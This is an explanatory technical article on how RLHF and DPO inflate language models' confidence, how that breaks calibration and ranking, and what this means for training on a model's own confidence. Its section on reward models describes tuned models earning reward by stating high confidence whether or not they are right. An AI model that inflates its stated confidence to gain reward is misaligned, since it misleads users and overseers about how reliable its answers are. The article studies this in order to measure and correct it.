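# Training a language model on its own confidence after preference tuning has distorted it

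## Confidence, calibration and three ways to train on confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. Its confidence is a number, taken from those probabilities or from what the model writes, that estimates whether an answer is right. Getting this number takes far less effort than having a person check the answer, so where no answer key exists, many training methods use it to decide which examples to keep, how much each example counts, or which answers to reward. But most released models have gone through preference tuning, which fits a model to human or AI judgements of its answers and usually leaves its confidence too high. Which uses of confidence still work on such a model, and which repairs help, depends on what the tuning has damaged. Some methods still work if confidence is only too high across the board, but hardly any work if it no longer ranks right answers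 above wrong ones.

### From raw text to a tuned model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts its parameters to predict each next one. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and some facts about the calendar. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on questions with good answers, so that it learns the question-and-answer format.

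In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, people pick the better of two answers to a prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, such that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

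Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. For each pair of a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. In effect DPO raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. RLHF and DPO are the two main forms of preference tuning, and neither objective has a term for whether the probability of an answer matches its chance of being right.

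Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives ten points if it is correct and zero otherwise. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a recent open recipe, put its base models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The release also included variants that went straight from the base model to RLVR, with no preference tuning. An instruct model is a released model that follows instructions, usually after all these stages.

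RLVR needs an answer key, which is expensive to write and hard to get in fields where few people can check the work. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) say in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that researchers have turned to signals from the model itself because of this shortage.

### Four kinds of confidence

Take the question "Which city is the capital of Australia?", a model that answers "Canberra", and some invented numbers.

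The answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gives. If the answer is two tokens, "Can" at 0.75 and then "berra" at 0.96, its probability is their product, 0.72. Multiplying many factors below one makes the probability of a long answer tiny, so researchers often average over the tokens instead. When the options are fixed, they divide the answer's probability by the total for all permitted options. For open questions, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, asked the model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" as a share of the total for "Yes" and "No".

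To measure the vote share, we sample the model repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. If seven of ten samples end in Canberra, two in Sydney and one in Melbourne, Canberra's vote share is 0.7. When the model answers immediately, the vote share is roughly the same as the answer probability but takes longer to compute. When the model reasons first, the two differ because the answer probability depends on a single line of reasoning, while the vote share averages over many.

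Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) defines it as the average of −log(V·p) over all V tokens in the vocabulary and all positions in the answer, where p is the probability of a token at a position. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 at one position score 0.60, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. A uniform distribution scores zero, and there is no upper limit. The score at a position does not depend on which token has the 0.97, so a model that gives that probability to "Sydney" scores the same.

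Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "Canberra, 90% sure". It is the only one of the four kinds of confidence that an ordinary user sees, and it can differ from the others.

### Level and ranking

Calibration is about the level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a count: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps by bin size:

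ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Halving or squaring every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged because only the order matters. ECE requires a confidence that can be read as a probability, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that a token-level score need not be one. A self-certainty of 2.08, for example, has to be converted into a probability before it can be used to compute ECE.

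The two measures can disagree badly on real models. These figures come from Xie and colleagues, who tested models on choosing sentence endings (HellaSwag), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B, HellaSwag | 83.3% | 0.016 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 54.2% | 0.255 | 0.829 |
| Gemma-3 12B, TriviaQA | 72.0% | 0.231 | 0.814 |
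| Qwen3-4B after further DPO, GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.047 | 0.629 |

In the top two rows, GLM-4 and Qwen3-4B rank their answers equally well, but one has sixteen times the ECE of the other. The bottom row has a respectable ECE, largely because nearly every answer is right and confidence is high, but its ranking is not far above chance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes an extreme case of this, in which a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence is useless for telling one answer from another.

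So a good ECE is weak evidence of good ranking. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement between samples and an internal signal, and found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate statistically. This comparison is approximate because the pooled ECEs cover somewhat different questions for each signal. Yet agreement between samples had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that it much better separated questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Training can even improve calibration while making ranking worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), standard reinforcement learning aimed at calibration improved ECE while AUROC fell.

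Too high a level of confidence can also destroy the ranking by creating ties. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which a model with confidence 1.0 on every answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Vote share easily reaches 1.0. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten of the tuned model's answers amounted to the same one, so the vote share was 1.0 whether that answer was right or wrong. Token-level uncertainty still weakly separated right answers from wrong ones on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

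Sometimes ties in confidence come only from rounding. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found that a small Qwen model put at least 0.999999 on its chosen option for 283 of 600 questions. Many of those would have tied if stored as ordinary probabilities, but no two questions tied when stored as exact log-probabilities, so they could still be ranked by confidence.

### Keeping only the confident answers

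The simplest way to train on confidence is to filter answers by it. A model answers questions that have no answer key, and the next round of training treats its most confident answers, called pseudo-labels, as correct. The filter can use a threshold (keep every answer with confidence of 0.9 or above) or a quota (keep the most confident 60%), and preference tuning affects the two quite differently.

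Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Group A has 60 answers, 90% of them right, and group B has 40, 55% of them right. That makes 6 wrong answers in A and 18 in B. Before tuning, the model's confidence is 0.90 on A and 0.60 on B, close to its actual accuracy. A threshold of 0.9 keeps A and drops B, so 10% of the labels kept for training are wrong. Tuning then raises confidence to 0.97 on A and 0.95 on B without changing any answers. The same threshold now keeps all 100, and 24% of the labels are wrong. A quota that keeps the most confident 60% still selects exactly group A, because A still ranks above B.

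Raising the threshold, say to 0.96, would also restore the old result, but finding the value that is now equivalent to 0.9 normally takes labelled answers.

If the two groups' confidences are swapped, A has 0.95 and B has 0.97. A threshold of 0.95 or lower then keeps every answer, and 24% of them are wrong. A threshold above 0.95 but no higher than 0.97 keeps only group B, where 45% are wrong, and anything higher keeps nothing. The quota keeps all of B and 20 answers from A, so 20 of its 60 answers are wrong. Every filter that keeps some answers and drops others leaves a higher share of wrong answers than using no filter.

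| | Confidence, A / B | ECE | AUROC | Wrong labels, threshold 0.9 | Wrong labels, top 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.73 | 10% | 10% |
| After, order intact | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.202 | 0.73 | 24% | 10% |
| After, order swapped | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.198 | 0.27 | 24% | 33% |

ECE is slightly better in the swapped case, even though no correction that preserves the order of the answers can help there. Keeping the least confident answers would work, but knowing that requires labels.

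Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that data filtering relies on calibrated confidence without anyone checking the calibration. The warning applies to thresholds, which need the confidence level to be correct as well as the ranking. A quota needs only a correct ranking, but it keeps a fixed share of the answers however unreliable they are. If every question in a batch came from group B, the old threshold would have rejected the whole batch, while a 60% quota would keep 24 answers, nearly half of them wrong. Somebody also has to choose the quota. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which trains a reward model on its own filtered labels, tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 million examples per round and found that 0.5 million worked best.

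AUROC is also an imperfect guide to a quota's effect, because it averages over all pairs of answers, while a quota keeps only the most confident ones. Sumit and colleagues trained their model on its own answers for five rounds, without preference data. AUROC barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.704, but accuracy among the most confident fifth of the answers fell from 87% to 80%.

*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared correct solutions to the same mathematics problems and found that low-confidence ones made better training data than high-confidence ones. So even if confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, training on only the most confident answers might leave out the more useful correct ones.

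### Weighting examples by confidence

A gentler method keeps every example and multiplies its contribution to the training loss by its confidence, so the ratios between confidences matter. Before tuning, an answer from group B counts two-thirds as much as one from group A, and wrong answers carry 21% of the total weight. Tuning keeps the order intact but makes the confidences nearly equal, so the weighting has almost no effect, even though nothing visibly fails. B now counts 98% as much as A, and wrong answers carry 24% of the weight, the same as with no weighting.

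Weights based on rank avoid this. If the higher group always counts double, wrong answers carry 19% of the weight both before and after tuning. Kang and colleagues also used ranks when they combined self-certainty with voting at answer time. Summing the scores of matching answers depends too much on the scale of the scores, so they ranked the N answers and gave the one at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. With p = 0 this is a plain majority vote, and a larger p gives more weight to the most confident answers. Rank weights still fail in the swapped case, because they then favour group B.

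Some methods, such as the focal loss, instead give less weight to tokens that the model already predicts with high probability. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, the focal loss improved the ranking (AUROC 0.742, against 0.704 for ordinary self-training) but made an initially calibrated model underconfident by 13 points.

### Paying confidence as a reward

The most ambitious use of confidence makes it the goal of training. Reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLVR, but the reward is a number derived from the model rather than a checker's verdict. He and colleagues sort the variants into two families. The first rewards certainty, measured by self-certainty, low entropy (a measure of how spread out the next-token distribution is), or the probability of the whole answer. It assumes that confident answers tend to be right. The second rewards agreement between samples, assuming that consistent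 answers tend to be right. In its simplest form, each sample that matches the majority answer gets one point and the rest get nothing.

How accurate the level and ranking of confidence must be depends on how the algorithm uses the reward. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that outperform the rest of the group. Adding 0.2 to every confidence doesn't change this comparison, so an inflated level does no direct harm. The comparison depends on the ranking among answers *to the same question*, which an AUROC over many questions does not measure. A model can get a good AUROC by having high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones, even if it prefers a wrong answer on every hard question. Ties also matter, because if all samples agree, majority voting gives them the same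 reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

A few designs depend on the level of confidence. He and colleagues describe R-Zero, in which one model writes problems for another, the solver, and gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%. If tuning has raised the solver's confidence on every problem, that target no longer identifies moderately difficult ones.

Filters and weights use the model's confidence as a fixed input, at least within a round. A confidence reward trains the model to raise its confidence, which can happen without any answer becoming more accurate. He et al. show that these rewards all push towards sharpening, a shift of probability to the answers that the model already prefers. This helps if the model puts 0.72 on Canberra, but if it puts 0.6 on Sydney and 0.3 on Canberra, the same reward trains it towards the wrong answer while its confidence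 keeps rising.

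## How preference tuning inflates a model's answer probabilities

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published two plots of the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, one after pretraining and one after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints both. The questions came from MMLU, a test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects, and confidence was the probability the model gave each answer letter. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after reinforcement learning.

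Developers have published little on this since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration figures. Later evidence comes mostly from outside researchers studying models with downloadable weights.

### Why pretraining gives calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the training data contains 100 questions that the model cannot tell apart, and the answer is A in 60 of them and B in 40. If the model always gives A the probability p, its average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. At p = 0.9 it rises to 0.98, because the loss on the 40 questions with answer B is much higher. Minimising this loss, which statisticians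 call maximum likelihood estimation, therefore pulls the probability towards the answer's frequency in the data.

If the model instead earns one point per right answer, choosing A 60% of the time earns an average of 52 points per 100 questions, and choosing A every time earns 60. The model therefore scores highest by giving A a probability of 1, even though A is right only 60% of the time.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the first half of this argument from single letters to whole answers, which a model can phrase in many ways. They grouped sampled answers by meaning and used the most common answer's share of the samples as the model's confidence. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of this confidence would lower its cross-entropy loss. Suppose answers with a 70% share are right only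 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by moving some probability away from the leading answer whenever its share is 70%. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell before it starts writing how its answers will be distributed. This step is an assumption, but the experiments fit it. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered without reasoning first were well calibrated, including the small ones. RLHF and DPO do not minimise cross-entropy, so the argument gives no reason to expect good calibration after them, though it does not rule it out.

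### What a reward does to the odds

RLHF does not push probabilities all the way to 1, because it penalises drift. It maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the starting one. The best possible distribution under this objective has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, and r(y) is its reward. For two answers, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward gap/β). Say a model starts with a 60/40 split, the reward model scores the first answer one point higher, and β is 0.5. Training raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, or about a 92/8 split. With β at 0.1, the first answer ends up at 99.997%.

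The formula doesn't account for which answer is true, so the first answer gets 92% even if it scored higher because of its tone. That figure is accurate only if answers given 92% on similar questions are right 92% of the time. A reward model that reliably scores true answers higher can therefore raise both confidence and accuracy, and the harm comes from any rise in confidence beyond the rise in accuracy.

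The formula also shows how tuning can distort the probabilities but preserve their ranking. Suppose the model starts at 80/20 on a second question. If the reward gap is again 1, the leading answer rises to 97%, still above the 92% on the first question. If the gap is only 0.2, it rises to 86%, and the ranking of the two questions reverses. Tuning therefore preserves the ranking when the gap is similar on every question, but can change it when the gap varies a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

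### Preference collapse

DPO exaggerates in the same way. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and the starting model gives them equal probability. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(β × the change in log-odds) equals 0.7, so the log-odds have to rise by 0.85/β. With β at 0.5, the model ends up favoring answer 1 by 84 to 16, and with β at 0.05, by over twenty million to one. In practice, most pairs have a single label rather than a 70/30 split. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the log-odds rise, so no finite log-odds minimize it.

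In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse, meaning that the model favours one answer over the other more strongly than people do. They argue that the tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model concentrates its probability on one of the letters A to D whether or not that letter is right. This is observed in trained models and does not follow from the DPO objective itself. A similar concentration appears when there is no right answer. According to Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. They also cite earlier work in which each stage, from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation, made a model's outputs less varied.

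Xiao and colleagues tracked one model, Llama 3.1 8B trained with the Tulu 3 recipe, through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They describe pretrained models as typically well calibrated; after DPO this one had an ECE of 0.195. Across the four tuned models that they studied, the figure ran from 14.22% to 20.10% on a mix of general, medical and elementary science questions:

| Tuned model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on harder school science |
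|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 43.4% | 0.142 | 0.085 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.132 |

Xiao and colleagues picked these models partly for their poor calibration, and left out Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests, so the four are not typical. The lowest figure, Vicuna's, is also doubtful evidence about preference tuning, because they list Vicuna as an RLHF model but describe its training as fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. Further fine-tuning on labelled questions lowered the figures for all four models to between 0.024 and 0.065.

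Nakkiran and colleagues ran the cleanest test of which training stage causes the miscalibration. They compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and a version that also had DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained on cross-entropy, were better calibrated.

### Newer and larger models

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and instruct models of up to 70 billion parameters on MMLU. They ran each instruct model twice, first with the base model's plain prompt and then in the chat format that users see.

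| ECE on MMLU | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every instruct model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. On average, the training added 0.131 to the ECE, and the chat format added another 0.027. In each family the larger instruct model was better calibrated than the smaller one, but size does not remove the problem, since Gemma 3 27B is worse calibrated than Llama 3.1 8B. These comparisons cover everything that happens between the base and the released model, so they do not show how much of the increase is due to preference tuning. They also do not fully agree with Xiao and colleagues on Meta's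 Llama 3.1 8B, whose ECE of 0.118 or 0.167 is too high to count as decent calibration. The two groups used different prompts and questions, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

OpenAI's later models also give inflated probabilities. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o had a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. Those questions can't be ranked by confidence. The tendency varied strongly between developers' models.

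### One model, three kinds of further training

Xie and colleagues compared the training objectives by training three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a released model with 4 billion parameters, on the same 35,000 examples for 1,600 steps each. They used supervised fine-tuning for one copy, GRPO for another and DPO for the third. Four of the seven test tasks had fixed options (yes/no questions about a passage, common-sense questions, news topics and sentence endings). The other three had open answers (school mathematics, and trivia with and without retrieved documents), and for these they measured confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was correct.

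None of this training used human preferences. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DPO trained the model to prefer the correct label over a random wrong one or, for mathematics and trivia answers, a correct response over an empty string. The starting model had also already been trained with GRPO, and Xie and colleagues tested no base model. The experiment therefore shows how each objective affects a model whose confidence is already distorted, but it cannot show how the distortion arose.

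| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about four-fifths of the calibration error and improved the ranking too, while more GRPO or DPO left most of the distortion in place. ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and AUROC fell only under DPO, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that both methods "degraded" the reliability of confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without any change in confidence. This cannot explain the results on trivia without documents, where accuracy moved by less than a point while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and 0.172 with DPO. On that task,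 the training also moved the point at which confidence jumps from near 0 to near 1 closer to the answers that are right half the time.

Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to each task into ten equal groups by confidence. On the yes/no questions, the starting model had an average confidence of 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, yet accuracy across those nine rose steadily from 65% to almost 100%. These answers look equally certain only because of rounding, as with the small Qwen model that Sumit and colleagues tested.

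At the other end of the scale, confidence was too low. The starting model gave the bottom tenth of its trivia answers a confidence of 0.000, and 16.5% of them were right. After GRPO, the fifth group from the bottom had an average confidence of 0.011 and was right 44% of the time. Training had therefore pushed this kind of confidence towards both extremes, rather than only inflating it.

Because so few confidence values fall in the middle, changing a confidence threshold has little effect. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a set value. Raising that value from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a look-up only from 25% to 31%, compared with an increase from 2% to 84% for the copy with supervised fine-tuning.

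The repair depends on whose solutions the model learns from. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, the school mathematics test, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.09% because those solutions are written in a different style from the model's own. They then used self-distillation, sampling solutions from the model itself and training on the first one that reached the correct answer to each problem. Accuracy rose to 94.62%. The method needs an answer key to pick out the correct solutions. It also trained the model on its own answers, labelled right or wrong, from the same tasks used in the test, so some of the gain in AUROC may be newly learned rather than recovered from before preference tuning.

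### How well the ranking holds up

Xie and colleagues also tested five released models without any further training. Average AUROC ranged from 0.749 to 0.810, while average ECE ranged from 0.111 to 0.256. The models' confidence is usable for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and fairly similar across models in that respect, but its level is unreliable and varies more. This fits the idea that tuning damages discrimination less than level, but without base models for comparison, these figures can't show how much discrimination was lost.

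The averages also combine results that differ widely between tasks. Further DPO cut AUROC on school mathematics from 0.773 to 0.629 and on the yes/no questions from 0.817 to 0.761, but raised it on sentence endings from 0.809 to 0.850. GRPO lowered AUROC on news topics from 0.750 to 0.700 and raised it on trivia without documents from 0.829 to 0.869. Among the released models, the lowest AUROC was 0.683, for Gemma 3 12B on news topics.

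How the answer's probability is calculated can matter more than the training. Gemma 3 4B's average AUROC drops from 0.748 to 0.538 if the answer's probability is not divided by the total for all permitted answers. On the yes/no questions it is 0.457, which is worse than chance. The division makes almost no difference for GLM-4 9B. For this reason alone, a training method that uses raw answer probabilities could work on one model and fail on another.

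### Exceptions

Tuned models can also be underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues let instruct models reason step by step on GSM8K, the most frequent answer was almost always right but often won by a modest margin, so accuracy was close to 100% while confidence, measured by vote share, was well below that. On harder mathematics problems, the same set-up produced overconfidence. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on both, so here reasoning disturbs calibration even without tuning. The theory requires a model to be able to predict how its answers will be distributed, which it cannot do before working through the problem.

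The effect of tuning also depends on the question format. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compared many measures of confidence before and after instruction tuning. On multiple-choice questions, many got worse, and the probability of the chosen option became "actively anti-calibrated" in the tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models. Outside multiple choice, some measures improved.

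Supervised fine-tuning can also worsen calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) used trivia questions to test models trained to reason at length, which is a different kind of training from preference tuning. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning had expected calibration errors 0.073 and 0.015 higher than their counterparts without reasoning training, and one with only reinforcement learning was 0.042 higher. Models with both kinds of training were better calibrated than their counterparts. Cross-entropy training fits a model's probabilities to the frequencies in its training text. If that text consists of confident solutions, those frequencies may not match how often the model is right.

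The oldest and most hopeful exception is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). It found that an RLHF model was badly miscalibrated, but that dividing all the log-probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 and rescaling them to sum to one largely fixed this on several tests. By the formula above, this can work exactly only if tuning has multiplied every log-odds by the same factor, which happens when the reward gap is proportional to the preference the model already had. A constant gap adds to the log-odds instead. In the earlier example with a gap of 1, no single temperature restores both answers, because the one that went from 60% to 92% needs a temperature of 5.9 and the one that went from 80% to 97% needs 2.4. The success of a single temperature suggests that RLHF had mostly scaled up the preferences this model started with. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement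 learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature can undo.

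## Why tuned models overrate their own answers

Preference tuning raises a model's stated confidence as well as its answer probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The two models with only supervised fine-tuning used a wide range of ratings, while their counterparts trained with RLHF or DPO mostly stayed near the top of the scale. Leng and colleagues traced much of this to the reward model, which gives higher scores to answers with high stated confidence.

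### A reward for sounding sure

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model after supervised fine-tuning. Developers replace its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single number, R. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected by a judge, to minimise

−log σ( R(chosen) − R(rejected) )

The reward model's loss is 0.69 when it gives both answers the same score and 0.13 when it scores the chosen answer two points higher. The trained reward model then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning, for which Leng and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO).

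This loss doesn't depend on why the judge chose an answer. If some feature is more common in chosen answers, the reward model can lower its loss by giving higher scores to answers that have it, and the language model can later earn reward just by producing that feature.

Leng and colleagues tested whether stated confidence works this way using RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and attached a random rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In some comparisons, the two answers differed only in their rating. In others, the chosen answer had the low rating and the rejected answer had the high one. The shares below exclude ties.

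| Reward model | High rating wins, same chosen answer | High rating wins, same rejected answer | Rejected answer wins, no ratings | Rejected answer wins, high rating against low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | 97% | 87% | 8% | 59% |
| OpenRLHF mixture (Llama 3 8B) | 97% | 94% | 17% | 52% |
| Tulu 2 7B, DPO | 60% | 59% | 25% | 36% |

Adding one line raised ArmoRM's chance of preferring the worse answer from 8% to 59%. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2, a DPO model, which can act as a reward model because the DPO loss defines a score for every answer.

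All fifteen reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favoured high ratings in this set-up, but the instruction contributed a lot to this result. Without it, ArmoRM scored the high rating above the low one on only 53% of rejected answers, and StableLM 2 12B favoured the low rating. Rejected answers are also not always wrong. One, on how to clean a car thoroughly, gives sensible advice about washing, vacuuming and waxing, so high confidence in it would be reasonable. The test therefore shows that the ratings strongly affect the score, but it overstates how often that effect is an error.

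Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this second weakness by using questions with known answers. They tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. All five scored a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with the hedge. When only the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The hedge could occur in any conversation, so this result also suggests how tuning could raise stated confidence when no training prompt asks for a rating.

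Fein and colleagues partly removed the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for confident and less confident versions of the same answers, took the difference, and subtracted that direction from later activations. In one model, this raised the correlation between the best-scoring confidence label (low, medium or high) and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, subtracting the full direction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Some of the second model's preference for high confidence was evidently justified, and the subtraction removed that part too.

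### Two repairs to the reward

Leng and colleagues' first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They take existing preference pairs, add the instruction to state confidence, and make two copies of each answer, one with a high rating and one with a low rating. The reward model then trains on the sum of two losses:

−log σ( R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low) ) − log σ( R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high) )

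The first term teaches the reward model to score a high confidence rating above a low one on a chosen answer, and the second teaches the opposite for a rejected answer. Neither term compares chosen with rejected answers, so the method starts from a reward model that can already tell them apart. The method needs no answer key because it uses the judge's choice as a proxy for correctness. This fails if both answers are right, so where the data included scores, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap in quality. After retraining, the OpenRLHF model favoured the high rating on 64% of chosen answers and 38% of rejected ones, down from 97% and 94%. When answers carried no ratings, it still picked the chosen one about as often as before.

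PPO-C, the second remedy, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during reinforcement learning. When an answer includes a rating, the method

1. removes the rating and has the reward model score the bare answer, giving r̂;
2. compares r̂ with Δ, a running average of recent scores, to judge whether the answer is better or worse than usual;
3. rescales the rating to a number s between 0 and 1, and pays r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5), with w set to 2.

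Suppose the average score, Δ, is 1. An answer that scores 3 receives a reward of 4.6 with a confidence rating of 9 and 1.8 with a rating of 2. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 with a rating of 9 and 0.6 with a rating of 2. High confidence now increases the reward only for answers that score above average.

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with both methods and tested them on six sets of questions covering mathematics, counting, science, common sense, misconceptions and professional knowledge. These are averages over the six when the models reasoned before answering:

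| | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.348 | 0.570 | 58.3% | 0.342 | 0.570 | 61.8% |
| PPO | 0.298 | 0.579 | 64.4% | 0.337 | 0.557 | 63.4% |
| PPO, asking for confidence | 0.348 | 0.538 | 63.9% | 0.333 | 0.554 | 63.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.256 | 0.573 | 66.1% | 0.272 | 0.602 | 63.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.208 | 0.575 | 65.8% | 0.296 | 0.596 | 64.3% |

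Both remedies lowered ECE without lowering average accuracy, but they improved ranking much less. AUROC rose by about 0.04 over ordinary PPO on Mistral and did not rise on Llama, and an AUROC of about 0.6 is still poor. On the misconceptions test, the ordinary PPO model strongly favoured a rating of 10 and the PPO-M model a rating of 9. A shift like that brings confidence closer to accuracy overall but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

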